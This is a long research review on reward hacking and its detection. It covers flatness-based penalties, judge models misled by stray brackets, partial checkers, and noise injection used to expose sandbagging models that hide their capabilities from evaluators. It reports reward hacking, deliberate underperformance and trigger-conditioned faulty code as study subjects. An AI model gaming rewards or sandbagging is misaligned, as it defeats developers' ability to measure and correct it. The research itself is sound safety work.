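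These bounds do not prove that exploits are sharp. Flatness limits the number of sharp pairs, and sharp pairs force the proxy to be wrong, but a proxy can also be wrong without them. The lower bound on its error is then zero, which allows any amount of error. A sharp peak in the weights also does not guarantee sharp pairs, because the theory only gives an upper limit on how common they are. Flatness therefore limits one source of error, and experiments would have to measure how many exploits come from it.

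The assumptions also fit text poorly. Language models choose from a discrete set of tokens, and there is no obvious distance between two answers. "The total is 17" and "The total is 18" differ by one character, but only one can be right. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning instead, but accept that a reward given only for the correct answer may still break the smoothness assumption.

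### Computing the penalty

The gradient of ‖∇J‖² involves second derivatives, which are expensive to compute for a large network. The researchers estimate it by comparing gradients at two nearby points. One update works as follows:

1. The policy generates a batch of outputs, the proxy scores them, and the program computes the gradient g₁ of the loss (the negative of the reward).
2. The program moves the weights by c·g₁, with c = 0.001, which is a small step in the direction that lowers the reward.
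3. It computes a second gradient, g₂, at the new weights, using the same outputs.
4. It restores the original weights and updates them with the combined gradient g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/c.

The extra term is large where the slope changes quickly, and it pushes the policy towards flatter regions. Where the slope hardly changes, g₂ is close to g₁ and the update is ordinary.

In the mathematics experiments γ was also 0.001, so the formula reduces to g₂ and the policy learns from the gradient at slightly worse weights. This is very close to sharpness-aware minimisation, an established method that trains a network against the worst weight change within a small radius. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies that method to reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, though it aims to improve reasoning rather than reduce exploits.

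Strictly, the second gradient needs new outputs from the displaced model. Sampling them would almost double the running time, and in a small test it gave a best win rate of only 53.0 per cent, compared with 58.4 per cent for reused outputs. This comparison is rough because each setting had only one run and the results varied erratically with γ. With reused outputs, the method adds little to the running time. In one experiment an update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the outputs took 7.4 seconds.

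### Sharpness in a summarisation run

Ackermann and colleagues measured sharpness itself in only one run, in which Pythia 1B, an open language model, learned to summarise Reddit posts. A reward model with 8 billion weights stood in for the true reward. It labelled the pairs used to train a smaller proxy reward model and evaluated Pythia's summaries.

This run used a KL penalty with *reference resets* instead of the explicit gradient penalty. Every 200 steps, the researchers replaced the KL penalty's reference model with the current policy. They expected the policy to settle into a flatter region before each reset, because ordinary gradient training already tends mildly towards flat regions in its late stages.

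At each checkpoint they drew 32 random weight perturbations v₁ to v₃₂ and recorded the largest drop in reward,

S(θ) = max over i of [J(θ) − J(θ + vᵢ)].

They also tracked the gradient norm ‖∇J‖ and the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of summaries from the current policy. After each reset, the gradient norm jumped while the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, the sharpness and the proxy's loss fell together.

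The agreement between the three curves is only suggestive, because a policy changes quickly after a reset and then settles down, and all three quantities could follow that cycle without one causing another. The run was also a success, so it does not show how sharpness changes when a policy starts using an exploit.

The measure has weaknesses too. The definition of a flat maximum covers every direction, but 32 random draws in a space of a billion dimensions will almost never come close to the worst direction. Sampling error also inflates the result, because each J is an average over a limited number of outputs. Even if the landscape were perfectly flat, the largest of 32 noisy drops would be about two standard errors above zero. If the policy's outputs became more uniform as it settled, this error would shrink, and the measured sharpness would fall even if the landscape stayed the same.

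Resets improved the final policies of three of the four models. With resets, the 8-billion-weight model preferred Pythia 1B's summaries to the reference summaries 78.1 per cent of the time, compared with 62.2 per cent under a fixed KL penalty. The rate rose from 68.5 to 76.4 per cent for Pythia 2.8B and from 54.1 to 70.2 per cent for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, but fell from 82.5 to 82.0 per cent for Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

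A weaker KL penalty does not explain these gains. In theory, the best policy after k rounds with penalty strength β is proportional to

π_start · exp(kR/β),

which is also the best policy for a single round with strength β/k. In practice, a fixed penalty of 0.06 reached about the same proxy reward after 1,200 steps as a penalty of 0.3 with resets, but a clearly lower true reward. Where the policy ends up must therefore depend on its route through weight space. Flatness could be the reason, but Ackermann and colleagues mention another one: each new reference holds the policy near the good region that it found in the previous round.

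### The judge and the stray brackets

The clearest exploit appeared in school mathematics. The policies, Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, answered word problems from GSM8K. A separate copy of the 1.5-billion-weight model acted as judge. It received the problem, the correct solution and the policy's answer, and rated correctness from 1 to 5. The policy also earned small rewards for using the right format.

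With no penalty, the judge's ratings of the smaller model rose sharply, while the model's accuracy on test problems peaked early and then declined. The model had learned to fill its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, which misled the judge even though the judge had the correct solution. The table gives the final accuracies in per cent, alongside the results for a reward that checks answers by rule.

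| Training | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The larger model lost almost all of its accuracy when trained on the judge's ratings without a penalty. Gradient regularisation kept most of the accuracy that the rule-based reward would have given the model. Its advantage over the KL penalty is less certain than it looks. The 0.5B figures average three runs, but the 1.5B figures have no reported spread. The researchers did not tune the strength of either penalty here. They also report trying a second learning rate for gradient regularisation and for training with no penalty, but not for the KL penalty.

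In the 0.5B run with no penalty, the gradient norm rose as the hacking began, which is the most relevant measurement for the claim about sharp peaks. Ackermann and colleagues did not perturb this model's weights to measure its sharpness. The gradient norm had tracked sharpness in the summarisation run, but that run used a different model and a different reward.

A rising gradient norm may only show that the policy is learning something new. Suppose one weight w controls whether the policy uses an exploit, which it does with probability p = s(w), where s is the sigmoid function. The exploit earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The expected reward is then p, and its gradient with respect to w is p(1 − p). The gradient is about 0.01 when p is 1 per cent, rises to 0.25 when p is 50 per cent, and falls back to about 0.01 when p is 99 per cent. An honest skill with the same reward would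 produce the same rise and fall.

The fully learned exploit in this example is also flat. Lowering w by 1 reduces the reward by 0.23 when p is 50 per cent, but by only 0.017 when p is 99 per cent. A Gaussian policy with fixed noise can never become this certain of an output, so the theory leaves out one way language models can reach a flat region. Whether an exploit looks fragile could therefore depend on when a tester adds noise.

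Varying the penalty's strength gives better evidence than correlations within a run. When the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B to summarise with different values of γ, stronger penalties gave a lower Bradley–Terry loss for the proxy. With a strong penalty, the loss fell below its value at the start of training. Slower learning alone should keep the loss near its starting value, so the penalty probably led the policy to outputs that the proxy judged more accurately. Part of the drop could still come from the pairs themselves, because the loss is lower when one summary in each pair is obviously better. The theoretical bound concerns only how far the proxy's loss exceeds the true reward's own loss.

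Gradient regularisation also helped where there was little to exploit. On MATH, a harder set of problems with a rule-based reward, training with it raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 1.5B from 46.3 to 57.6 per cent, while training without a penalty raised it to 54.8 per cent. On GSM8K, the unpenalised model focused slightly more on the format and got fewer answers right. Ackermann and colleagues regard this as a mild kind of reward hacking, but the format rewards were accurate and the policy merely gave them too much weight. Some of the method's benefit may come from more stable training, so better results do not prove that it works by avoiding sharp exploits.

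### Flattening the reward for image generators

Images have a more natural measure of distance than text. If two images differ too little to see, a person should like them equally well, so a reward model that scores them very differently is wrong about at least one. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) builds on this idea by comparing reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image make a classifier mislabel it.

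A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture through many small steps. In the methods they studied, a reward model scores the picture, and training follows the gradient of that score back through the pixels to the generator's weights. Kim and Sim define sharpness as the average drop

r(x) − min r(x + v),

where x is a generated image, r is its score, and the minimum is over pixel changes v shorter than a set length. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on scores from one reward model, HPS, and used two others, PickScore and ImageReward, as stand-ins for human preference. Over the course of training, sharpness had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward. As in the summarisation run, quantities that drift during the same run can correlate without a causal link. This is also sharpness with respect to pixels, so it does not tell us how quickly the exploit would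 disappear under noise in the generator's weights.

Their remedy trains on the worst score in a small neighbourhood instead of the score itself. The neighbourhood can consist of slightly altered images, of images from a generator with slightly altered weights, or of both together. (Averaging over random changes would be another option.) The reward model stays as it is. They tested the three versions with several existing training methods, including AlignProp and DRTune:

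| Method | Neighbourhood | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignProp | none | 25.12 | 20.35 | 0.032 |
| | images | 30.98 | 21.22 | 0.453 |
| | weights | 31.56 | 21.43 | 0.511 |
| | both | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| DRTune | none | 34.93 | 21.91 | 0.842 |
| | images | 35.09 | 21.83 | 0.878 |
| | weights | 34.81 | 21.83 | 0.853 |
| | both | 35.57 | 21.92 | 0.903 |

Using both neighbourhoods gave the best scores for both methods. Surprisingly, even HPS rose, the score that ordinary training maximises directly. If flattening only kept the generator off high, narrow peaks, HPS should have fallen while the other two scores rose. Ordinary AlignProp scored far below DRTune on HPS, so flattening seems to have helped AlignProp optimise as well as hack less. DRTune was already strong and gained little, and flattening over the weights alone slightly lowered two of its three scores.

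Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images, but say the study was too small for firm conclusions. The main results therefore depend on other reward models, which could share some of HPS's flaws.

### Exploits on flat ground

Ackermann and colleagues warn that a proxy might have maxima that are flat but wrong. Gradient regularisation could then cause reward hacking instead of preventing it, and a low gradient norm would be falsely reassuring. They did not see this in their experiments and knew of no proxy with such maxima.

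*Verifier Errors in RLVR* considers a checker that accepts every answer. The expected reward is always 1, so its gradient is zero and gradient regularisation has no effect, however many answers are wrong.

The same paper proves a more general limit. If two training runs differ only in whether the answers the checker accepts are all correct or half wrong, their outputs, rewards, weights and gradients are the same, because training never uses the true labels. Sharpness depends only on the weights and the proxy reward, so it is the same too. A sharpness measurement can therefore identify an exploit only under an assumption about the true reward, such as the smoothness that Ackermann and colleagues assume. Their theorem is consistent with this one, which makes no such assumption.

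In small simulated tasks, gradient regularisation raised the probability of a hack, both in a linear policy that began with correct answers, hacks and rejected answers equally likely, and in a small neural network.

In the paper's language-model experiment, Qwen2-0.5B had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits of the result. Each prompt included a hint with the right final pair and a wrong beginning. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of the answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. This exploit is flat in at least one sense, because changing any digit before the last two has no effect on the proxy reward, though it can change the true reward abruptly. The researchers did not perturb the weights, however, and noise might still have spoiled the final pair. When they checked a quarter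 of the accepted answers and trained against the errors they found, correctness reached 95.2 per cent.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) give a less artificial example. They trained a model with 4 billion weights to explain the decisions of access-control rules, which allow or block a request based on ten features. A program can work out which features determine each decision, so the true reward for an explanation is known. One proxy reward gave credit when the cited features were enough to settle the decision. Adding irrelevant features didn't forfeit this credit, and the model learned to pad its explanations. In one case it cited eight features when only three mattered. The proxy reward ended at 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true reward instead raised the true reward to 0.871 on average.

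The proxy is flat around a padded explanation, because adding or removing an irrelevant feature doesn't change the score. A padded explanation would therefore look safe under a test that only checked whether nearby outputs get similar scores. A second proxy, which measured only how many of the relevant features the explanation cited, had the same weakness and led to the same padding, with a proxy reward of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692.

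Arunkumar and colleagues also tried a proxy that checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. The reward reached its maximum almost immediately, and the model then had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps. The true reward drifted from 0.731 to 0.714, within the margin of error, so this was stagnation more than hacking. But it shows that a policy can have no gradient while the proxy gives good and bad explanations the same score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes another way for training to slow down around poor outputs. If the proxy scores a bad answer above the policy's current average but below the best answer, the policy can stall near the bad one.

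Whether an exploit is sharp probably depends on the flaw it uses. Stray brackets may confuse a judge only when they follow a fairly specific pattern, so a small change to the outputs could break the effect. A checker that ignores part of the answer accepts anything in that part, so a policy can change a good deal without losing reward. Noise in the weights would therefore be more likely to destroy the judge exploit than the checker exploit, even if both policies had hacked their rewards to the same extent.

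## Adding noise to models that hide what they can do

The clearest test of whether weight noise can destroy one behaviour and spare the rest of a model involves *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. A sandbagging model answers test questions badly when it could answer them well, perhaps so that its developers underestimate it. This is roughly the reverse of reward hacking, since the model has the ability but gives up the score. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice et al., 2024) tests whether noise restores the score.

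Adding noise might raise the test score of a model that hides what it can do. Guessing gets 25 per cent on a test with four choices per question, so a model that scores far below that must be working out the right answers and then avoiding them. If noise disrupts the avoidance before it damages the knowledge, the score rises. An ordinary model has no avoidance to disrupt, so its score should mostly fall, although a few random changes improve ordinary models too.

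### The procedure and its results

Tice and colleagues added Gaussian noise to a model's weights, raising σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, and repeated this with five random draws. They ran multiple-choice benchmarks on the noisy copies and divided the best noisy score by the original model's score. A result above 1 means some noisy copy beat the original. The largest σ is ten times the level at which Dailey and colleagues' Sudoku solvers lost much of their reward.

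The researchers produced sandbagging in three ways. Some models were prompted to answer wrongly. Others had gone through *password-locking*, fine-tuning that makes a model do badly unless its input contains a password. In the third case, the environment rewarded low scores, though nobody told the model to do badly.

The contrast varied widely across models and tests. On AI2, a set of school science questions, the ratio for Microsoft's Phi-3-medium was 1.03 normally and 10.29 when it was sandbagging. On WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, the ratio for Meta's Llama-3-8B was 1.07 normally and 1.18 when sandbagging. A classifier that used the models' responses to noise to identify the sandbaggers was right 96.2 per cent of the time, and a simpler linear one 86.7 per cent. In the third setting, noise brought out the full performance of Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights,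 according to the version presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. This is the most realistic of the three cases, but the prompt behind it is brittle, so the evidence is narrow.

The raw scores are more informative than the ratios, which are hard to compare across models because the prompts were different. The Phi-3 prompt asked for nearly all answers to be wrong, while the prompt for Llama and Mistral asked for about three-quarters to be wrong. If Llama followed its instructions exactly and scored 25 per cent, a ratio of 1.18 would mean a rise to 29.5 per cent, and even a perfect score would give a ratio of only 4. Phi-3 had much more room to rise, because no score can exceed 100 per cent and its ratio of 10.29 therefore implies a starting score below 10 per cent. If it started at 5 per cent, noise that reduced it to guessing would raise its score to 25 per cent, a ratio of 5, while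 a ratio of 10.29 would mean a score of 51 per cent, which takes knowledge. But if it started at 2.4 per cent, guessing alone would be enough to give a ratio of about 10.29.

### The best of many draws

Taking the best noisy score also lets chance inflate the ratio. Suppose an ordinary model has a true accuracy of 60 per cent and a tester gives it 500 questions. The standard error of its score is √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or about 2.2 percentage points. If the tester makes a hundred noisy copies that are exactly as able as the original, and their scores vary independently, the best one will score about 2.5 standard errors above the average, at 65.5 per cent. The ratio will then be 1.09 although no copy is better than the original. With a true accuracy of 5 per cent, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 1.5. Scores vary less when the copies answer the same questions, but selection still raises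 the ratio, especially when the starting score is low. (The sharpness measure of Ackermann and colleagues has a similar bias.) A tester can avoid the bias by choosing the best copy on one half of the questions and scoring it on the other half.

A second problem remains even if every score is exact. If one noise draw in ten reveals the hidden ability, five draws have a 41 per cent chance of including at least one success. This helps an evaluator who wants to see what the model can do, because one working copy is enough. But someone who wants to know how narrow a behaviour is needs the one-in-ten rate. A behaviour that persists in nine draws out of ten is robust to noise at that σ, however much the tenth draw changes the result.

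### Later tests on trained models

Password-locking resembles a learned exploit more closely than prompted sandbagging does, because it changes the weights. A prompted sandbagger and its normal counterpart have the same weights and differ only in the text they receive. If noise ends prompted sandbagging, this therefore shows that the model's compliance with that instruction is fragile, but it gives very little evidence about behaviour trained into the weights.

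In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest in which one team trained five models, two of them to sandbag, and another team had to identify the sandbaggers. After the contest, with the answers known, the researchers added noise to the two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, both password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. They added the noise through small random matrices instead of disturbing each weight separately, and first checked that this reproduced the original effect on prompted models, where the ratio was typically about 2. On Cedar and Oak, the ratio averaged 1.094 for tasks on which they sandbagged and 1.038 for other tasks. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018) but not consistent from task to task.

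Part of the gap between 2 and 1.094 could come from a lack of room, since these models hid only some of their ability. The scores with the password show how much there was to recover:

| Model and task | Score when sandbagging | Score with the password | Ratio for full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Cedar, GPQA Diamond (science) | 0.37 | 0.45 | 1.22 |
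| Cedar, Tic Tac Toe | 0.59 | 0.96 | 1.63 |
| Cedar, Intercode CTF (hacking) | 0.31 | 0.58 | 1.87 |
| Oak, Intercode CTF | 0.28 | 0.41 | 1.46 |

The average of 1.094 is well below these figures, even though selecting the best draw raises it. Noise raised Cedar's score by a factor of up to 1.25 on the first two tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, noise raised the score more than the password did, so some of that gain was probably luck.

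Noise also improved models that were not hiding anything, so it evidently reveals underperformance whatever the cause. Oak scored 0.80 on BIG-Bench Hard with or without its password, compared with 0.88 for the original Llama. It had not been trained to sandbag on that benchmark, and the drop was a side effect of its fine-tuning, but noise still raised its score. Across models and tasks, the ratio correlated at 0.74 with the shortfall from the original model, and the pattern was much the same with the password as without it.

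In *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a commentary on the contest, Taylor and Bloom partly blame the test models. A password-locked model performs better in some circumstances than in others, but so does an ordinary model that nobody has prompted well, so there may be no structural difference for noise to reveal. Cedar's training may matter too. It learned to sandbag by imitating the output probabilities of a weaker model, which doesn't require finding the right answer first and then avoiding it. The argument for expecting noise to help may therefore hardly apply to Cedar.

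Roger (2025), in *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, found a similar split when adding noise to a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input. When the prompt told a model to answer arithmetic questions like a toddler who can't count, noise clearly helped it give right answers, as long as it did not reason step by step. Noise did not help a password-locked model write out solutions to 32 mathematics problems when the model always chose its most likely next token. When it sampled more randomly, even the best of 100 noise vectors gave only a small gain. Training on the noisy model's successes did not help either. A written solution needs many correct steps in a row, while one lucky disturbance can be enough to get a multiple-choice answer right.

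Adding noise has had one partial success with trained models. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to write subtly faulty programs whenever its input included a line of code associated with safety evaluations. The model passed about 65 per cent of test cases without the line and about 20 per cent with it. They then added noise with σ from 0 to 0.03, three times at each level. As σ grew, accuracy fell steadily without the line but rose for a while with it, at σ up to about 0.02, before both collapsed towards zero.

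These levels of σ are not comparable with those of Tice and colleagues, because Jang and colleagues disturbed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that contains everything the fine-tuning changed. An adapter adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. With noise E in each, the product becomes

(B + E_B)(A + E_A) = BA + E_B A + B E_A + E_B E_A.

The entries of the last term have a standard deviation of σ²√r, where r is the number of columns in B. For σ = 0.02 and r = 16, this is only 0.0016. The two middle terms depend on the size of the trained adapter, so the same σ can disturb some adapters much more than others. This noise also targets the part of the model that contains the sandbagging, which probably gives the test its best chance of working. The model reasoned explicitly about underperforming, and Jang and colleagues expect such narrowly fine-tuned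 models to be easier to disrupt than stealthier ones.

### How quickly different behaviours fade

All these tests depend on whether noise disrupts the behaviour or the ability first. A reader of Roger's post suggests that deception is more complex than honesty and should fail first, but adds that on very hard tasks the ability might fail long before the deception does. Experiments on refusals, another behaviour that models acquire late in training, don't support either order as a general rule.

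Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights of four open models in random directions and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. The models kept refusing up to a certain distance and then abruptly began to comply, while general capability seemed to decline gradually from the start. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, attribute this difference to how refusal and capability were measured. A score based on the probability of the right answer changes smoothly with noise, while a score that counts right answers stays flat until a wrong answer becomes the most likely one. When they counted successes for every ability, all the curves stayed flat at first and then collapsed.

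The amount of noise that left scores unchanged still differed between abilities and models. For Qwen 2.5 7B, scores for basic knowledge and school mathematics were unchanged up to σ = 0.0015. Its coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 at σ = 0.003, to 0.45 at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006. Refusals withstood about as much noise as basic knowledge in the Qwen and Llama models, but much less in a Mistral model. Larger models tolerated more noise, with the 32-billion-weight Qwen model tolerating nearly twice as much as the 7-billion-weight one. *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (Shahani and Scheutz, 2025) reports that adding noise to activations raised harmful outputs by up to 27 per cent but left step-by-step reasoning largely intact.

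Attackers can search for prompts that make a particular model comply with harmful requests. Peng and colleagues also found that slightly perturbing the model's weights made such prompts much less successful. The stray brackets that misled Ackermann and colleagues' judge might be just as sensitive to small weight changes.

### The same test for an exploit

A tester could add noise to an exploiting checkpoint and plot its hack rate, true reward and general ability against σ. The proxy reward alone is not enough, because noise that disrupts the exploit may lower it, and so does ordinary damage. Disrupting sandbagging instead raises the visible score, which ordinary damage rarely does.

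Suppose a checkpoint hacks 60 tasks in a hundred and solves 20, earning reward on 80. At some σ it hacks only 20. If it now solves 55, the exploit has given way to an honest skill the model already had, and the proxy reward has barely changed. If it still solves 20 and its general ability is intact, the noise has destroyed the exploit and nothing has replaced it. This could easily happen, since two of Ward and colleagues' three ordinary runs collapsed after learning to cheat. If it solves 5 and can no longer write a working program, the exploit was no more fragile than the rest of the model. The curves for hacking, solving and general ability should all count successes on similar tasks, because a flat curve and a sloping one may differ only in how they were scored.

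Even a clear result would show how fragile a behaviour is, not how isolated it is in weight space. Cedar and Oak largely withstood random noise, but training on a single correct demonstration, for at most 64 steps, restored their full performance on the task. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with refusals in Qwen 2.5 7B. The model kept refusing under moderate random noise, but ten steps of training on harmful examples found a direction in which its refusals collapsed quickly while its mathematics, coding and general knowledge survived. An exploit could likewise survive every random draw and still be a few steps of targeted training away from honest behaviour.

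## Random changes around a pretrained model, and training on noisy weights

The noise tests described so far started from a model that already had the behaviour under study. A tester can also start from a pretrained model that rarely shows the behaviour, make many noisy copies, and measure the fraction that acquire it, called the behaviour's *density* around the pretrained weights. An exploit that fills a broad region near the starting point should appear in many copies, and an isolated one in almost none. Some algorithms also use noise during training, rewarding a model for the average performance of its noisy copies, which should reduce the reward from a narrow exploit.

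### Counting the copies that improve

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured the density of improvements on ordinary benchmarks. They added Gaussian noise to all the weights θ of a pretrained model, ran the noisy copy on a benchmark, and compared its score s with the original's. The density at margin m is

δ(m) = P[s(θ + σε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

the probability that a random copy beats the original by at least m. They used σ = 0.005 and 500 copies of each Qwen 2.5 model, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. As the models grew, the share of copies that at least matched the original rose from 0 to 64 per cent on GSM8K. On Countdown, the number puzzle described earlier, it rose from 8 to 60 per cent. The density of clear improvements also rose with size.

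If noise only reshuffled a model's answers to borderline questions, about half the copies would match or beat the original by luck, so a share of 60 per cent is not much above chance. Chen and colleagues found that larger models tolerate more noise, so part of the rise in density from small to large models may reflect that tolerance rather than a greater number of better models nearby.

Most of the copies that improved were specialists. Gan and Isola ranked 500 copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story ordering and chemistry, and found that noise that improved performance on one task often reduced it on another. A copy's rank on one task was less predictive of its rank on the others in larger models. A noisy copy that scores high on one proxy is therefore not necessarily a better model overall.

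A toy experiment by Gan and Isola suggests where the specialists come from. They trained a small network to continue curves, then made 1,000 noisy copies and looked for ones that continued a straight line well. Copies of an untrained network were useless. When the network had trained on a mixture of lines, waves and other shapes, noise switched it between those kinds of curve, and some copies continued the line much better than the original. A network trained only on lines was already nearly perfect without noise. Noise seems to bring out behaviours that pretraining has covered. If that holds for language models, an exploit that is common in public code, such as hardcoding an expected answer, should appear in more noisy copies than an odd one, such as the stray brackets that misled a judge model. Gan and Isola did not test this prediction.

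They also turned the noisy copies into a training method, RandOpt. It draws 5,000 copies with σ between 0.001 and 0.003, scores each on 200 training examples, keeps the best 50, and combines their answers to each new question by vote. On Countdown, this raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model, from 64.8 to 85.0 per cent. With the same computation, PPO reached 69.0 per cent and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm widely used for language models, reached 68.5. Much of the difference comes from the vote, since the models trained by other methods reached about 79 per cent when a vote over 50 answers was used for them too.

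### What the copies improved at

None of this work measured an exploit. Gan and Isola call a copy an expert if it does well on a benchmark, so the label depends only on the proxy reward. They also examined how the scores rose. On 12.3 per cent of all GSM8K test questions, a 3-billion-weight Qwen model got the answer wrong and its voting copies got it right. On another 19.0 per cent, the original model found the right number but wrote it in a form that the strict checker rejected, and the copies only fixed the format. These format fixes show that random noise can raise a proxy reward without adding mathematical ability, though they are not cheating, since the answers were correct.

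The researchers considered whether the models had been sandbagging and the noise only made them stop. They don't think so, because the method also improved the base version of OLMo 3, whose public training data and procedures show no sign of deliberate sandbagging.

Researchers selected noisy copies of an image generator by how well their pictures matched the word "blue", and described regions of weight space that favour bluish images. If a designer wanted good pictures but carelessly rewarded blue ones, models in such a region would exploit the reward, and random search would easily find them.

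In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) found a less artificial case in chemistry, where the task was to sort reactions into ten classes, some much more common than others. The selected noisy copies of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model together scored 24.9 per cent, while ordinary sampling with a vote never exceeded 6.9 per cent. But the copies chose the most common class on 76 per cent of the questions, and always choosing it would have scored 31.9 per cent, so the score had risen largely through guessing. This is the closest any of the density studies comes to an exploit, although the researchers observed it in 50 selected copies together and did not report how many random copies guess in this way.

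### Changing the output scores instead

Dufour and colleagues wrote their paper as a reply to Gan and Isola. They reproduced the gains but doubted that these say much about weight space. Noise in a single layer of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct already gave much of the improvement on Countdown. They then left the weights alone altogether and changed only the logits, the model's scores for the next token. Each copy receives one random number ε_v for every token v in the vocabulary and uses the same numbers at every step and on every question. The probability of a token becomes proportional to

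p(v) · exp(σε_v).

For example, if a token has a 10 per cent probability, adding 1 to its logit raises that to about 23 per cent. Each copy thus has a lasting bias towards some tokens over others. Selection and voting work as before.

Across models from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, these logit changes gave higher accuracy than weight noise in 13 of 15 comparisons on reasoning tasks and came within 0.6 points in the other two. On the MATH-500 problems, logit changes raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent, while the same number of weight changes raised it to 74.7 per cent. Logit changes usually did slightly worse than weight noise on programming, stories and chemistry. With 5,000 copies per method and Gan and Isola's original settings, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 comparisons, and each was better in three of the remaining six.

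Dufour and colleagues explain this with a linear approximation. A small change to the weights shifts the logits, and this shift accounts for most of the change's effect. At σ = 0.001, a linear estimate of the shifted logits reproduced 89.7 per cent of the cases in which weight noise changed the model's preferred token. The figure fell to 47.2 per cent at σ = 0.004 and 25.3 per cent at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured density at 0.005, so the approximation explains the gains from RandOpt better than it explains the density figures. Dufour and colleagues accept that useful structure may exist near the pretrained weights and argue only that the gains do not require it.

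On Countdown, a single model with the average of the selected copies' weights scored 68.4 per cent, barely above the original's 66.6, while the copies' vote reached about 91 per cent. One would expect this if the copies shared no common direction of improvement, because the average of 50 independent noise vectors is only about a seventh as long as one of them and leaves the model close to the original.

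A high density of reward-exploiting copies would be ambiguous. If a cheating answer begins with a token that already has a fairly high probability, any disturbance that raises that probability will make the model cheat more often. Repeating the count with changes to the logits instead of the weights can show whether weight noise has any further effect.

### Wider regions contain more experts

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested whether random noise is more likely to produce a behaviour when the region that produces that behaviour is wide. They trained 18 language models to show nine behaviours. Four were traits, such as answering in a given language or persona, three were simple operations, such as copying the input, and two used an arbitrary cipher or lookup table. For each behaviour they kept the original weights fixed and trained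 a *shift*, which is one vector per layer, added to the model's internal state whatever the input.

To measure a region's size, they rescaled and rotated the trained shift and measured how much of the behaviour remained. In the median case, at least half of the gain survived at lengths from 0.61 to 1.86 times the original, and at rotations of up to 50 degrees. Rotating one trait's shift towards another's halved the gain after only 26 degrees. A region can therefore look wide in random directions but be much narrower towards a competing behaviour, such as from an exploit towards honest work.

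They then searched for the same behaviours with weight noise. They drew 300 noisy copies at several noise levels, kept the 20 that scored best on one set of prompts, and counted how many still beat the original on a second set, which avoids the selection bias described earlier. On GSM8K, which they used as a check, only about 4 of the 20 selected copies passed on average, and for 6 of the 18 models none did.

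The search found experts for at least one of the nine behaviours in 8 of the 18 models. Across the 72 model-behaviour pairs in those eight models, region size and expert density had a rank correlation of 0.43. The share of pairs with an expert rose from zero in the narrowest quarter of regions to 17 per cent in the widest quarter. The three behaviours with the narrowest regions had no expert in any model.

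This supports the idea that random search finds wide regions, but the evidence is modest. Even in the widest quarter, 17 per cent is only a few pairs. Pairs that share a model or a behaviour are not independent, and behaviours with larger regions were also stronger, so width may not be the only cause. The widths describe shifts in the models' internal states, not their weights. All nine behaviours are harmless, so the study gives no density for an exploit either.

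Gröger and colleagues also trained the shift for each behaviour from three random seeds and tested five evenly spaced points on the straight line between two of the resulting shifts. The worst point kept a median of 99 per cent of the gain, so two shifts trained separately for the same behaviour usually lie in the same region. The researchers did not report results for lines between shifts for different behaviours, which would be closer to a path from an exploit to honest work.

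### Training on the average of noisy copies

Researchers had long used evolution strategies, which move a model towards its best-scoring noisy copies, on networks with up to a few million weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied one to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion. In most of their experiments, one round of training works as follows:

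1. The program draws 30 noise vectors ε₁ to ε₃₀ and makes 30 copies with weights θ + σεₙ, where σ = 0.001.
2. Each copy answers the training questions, always choosing its most likely next token, and receives a reward Rₙ.
3. The program subtracts the mean reward of the 30 copies from each Rₙ and divides by their standard deviation, which gives a score Zₙ.
4. It updates the original weights to θ + α · (1/30) · Σ Zₙεₙ, with α = 0.0005, and discards the copies.

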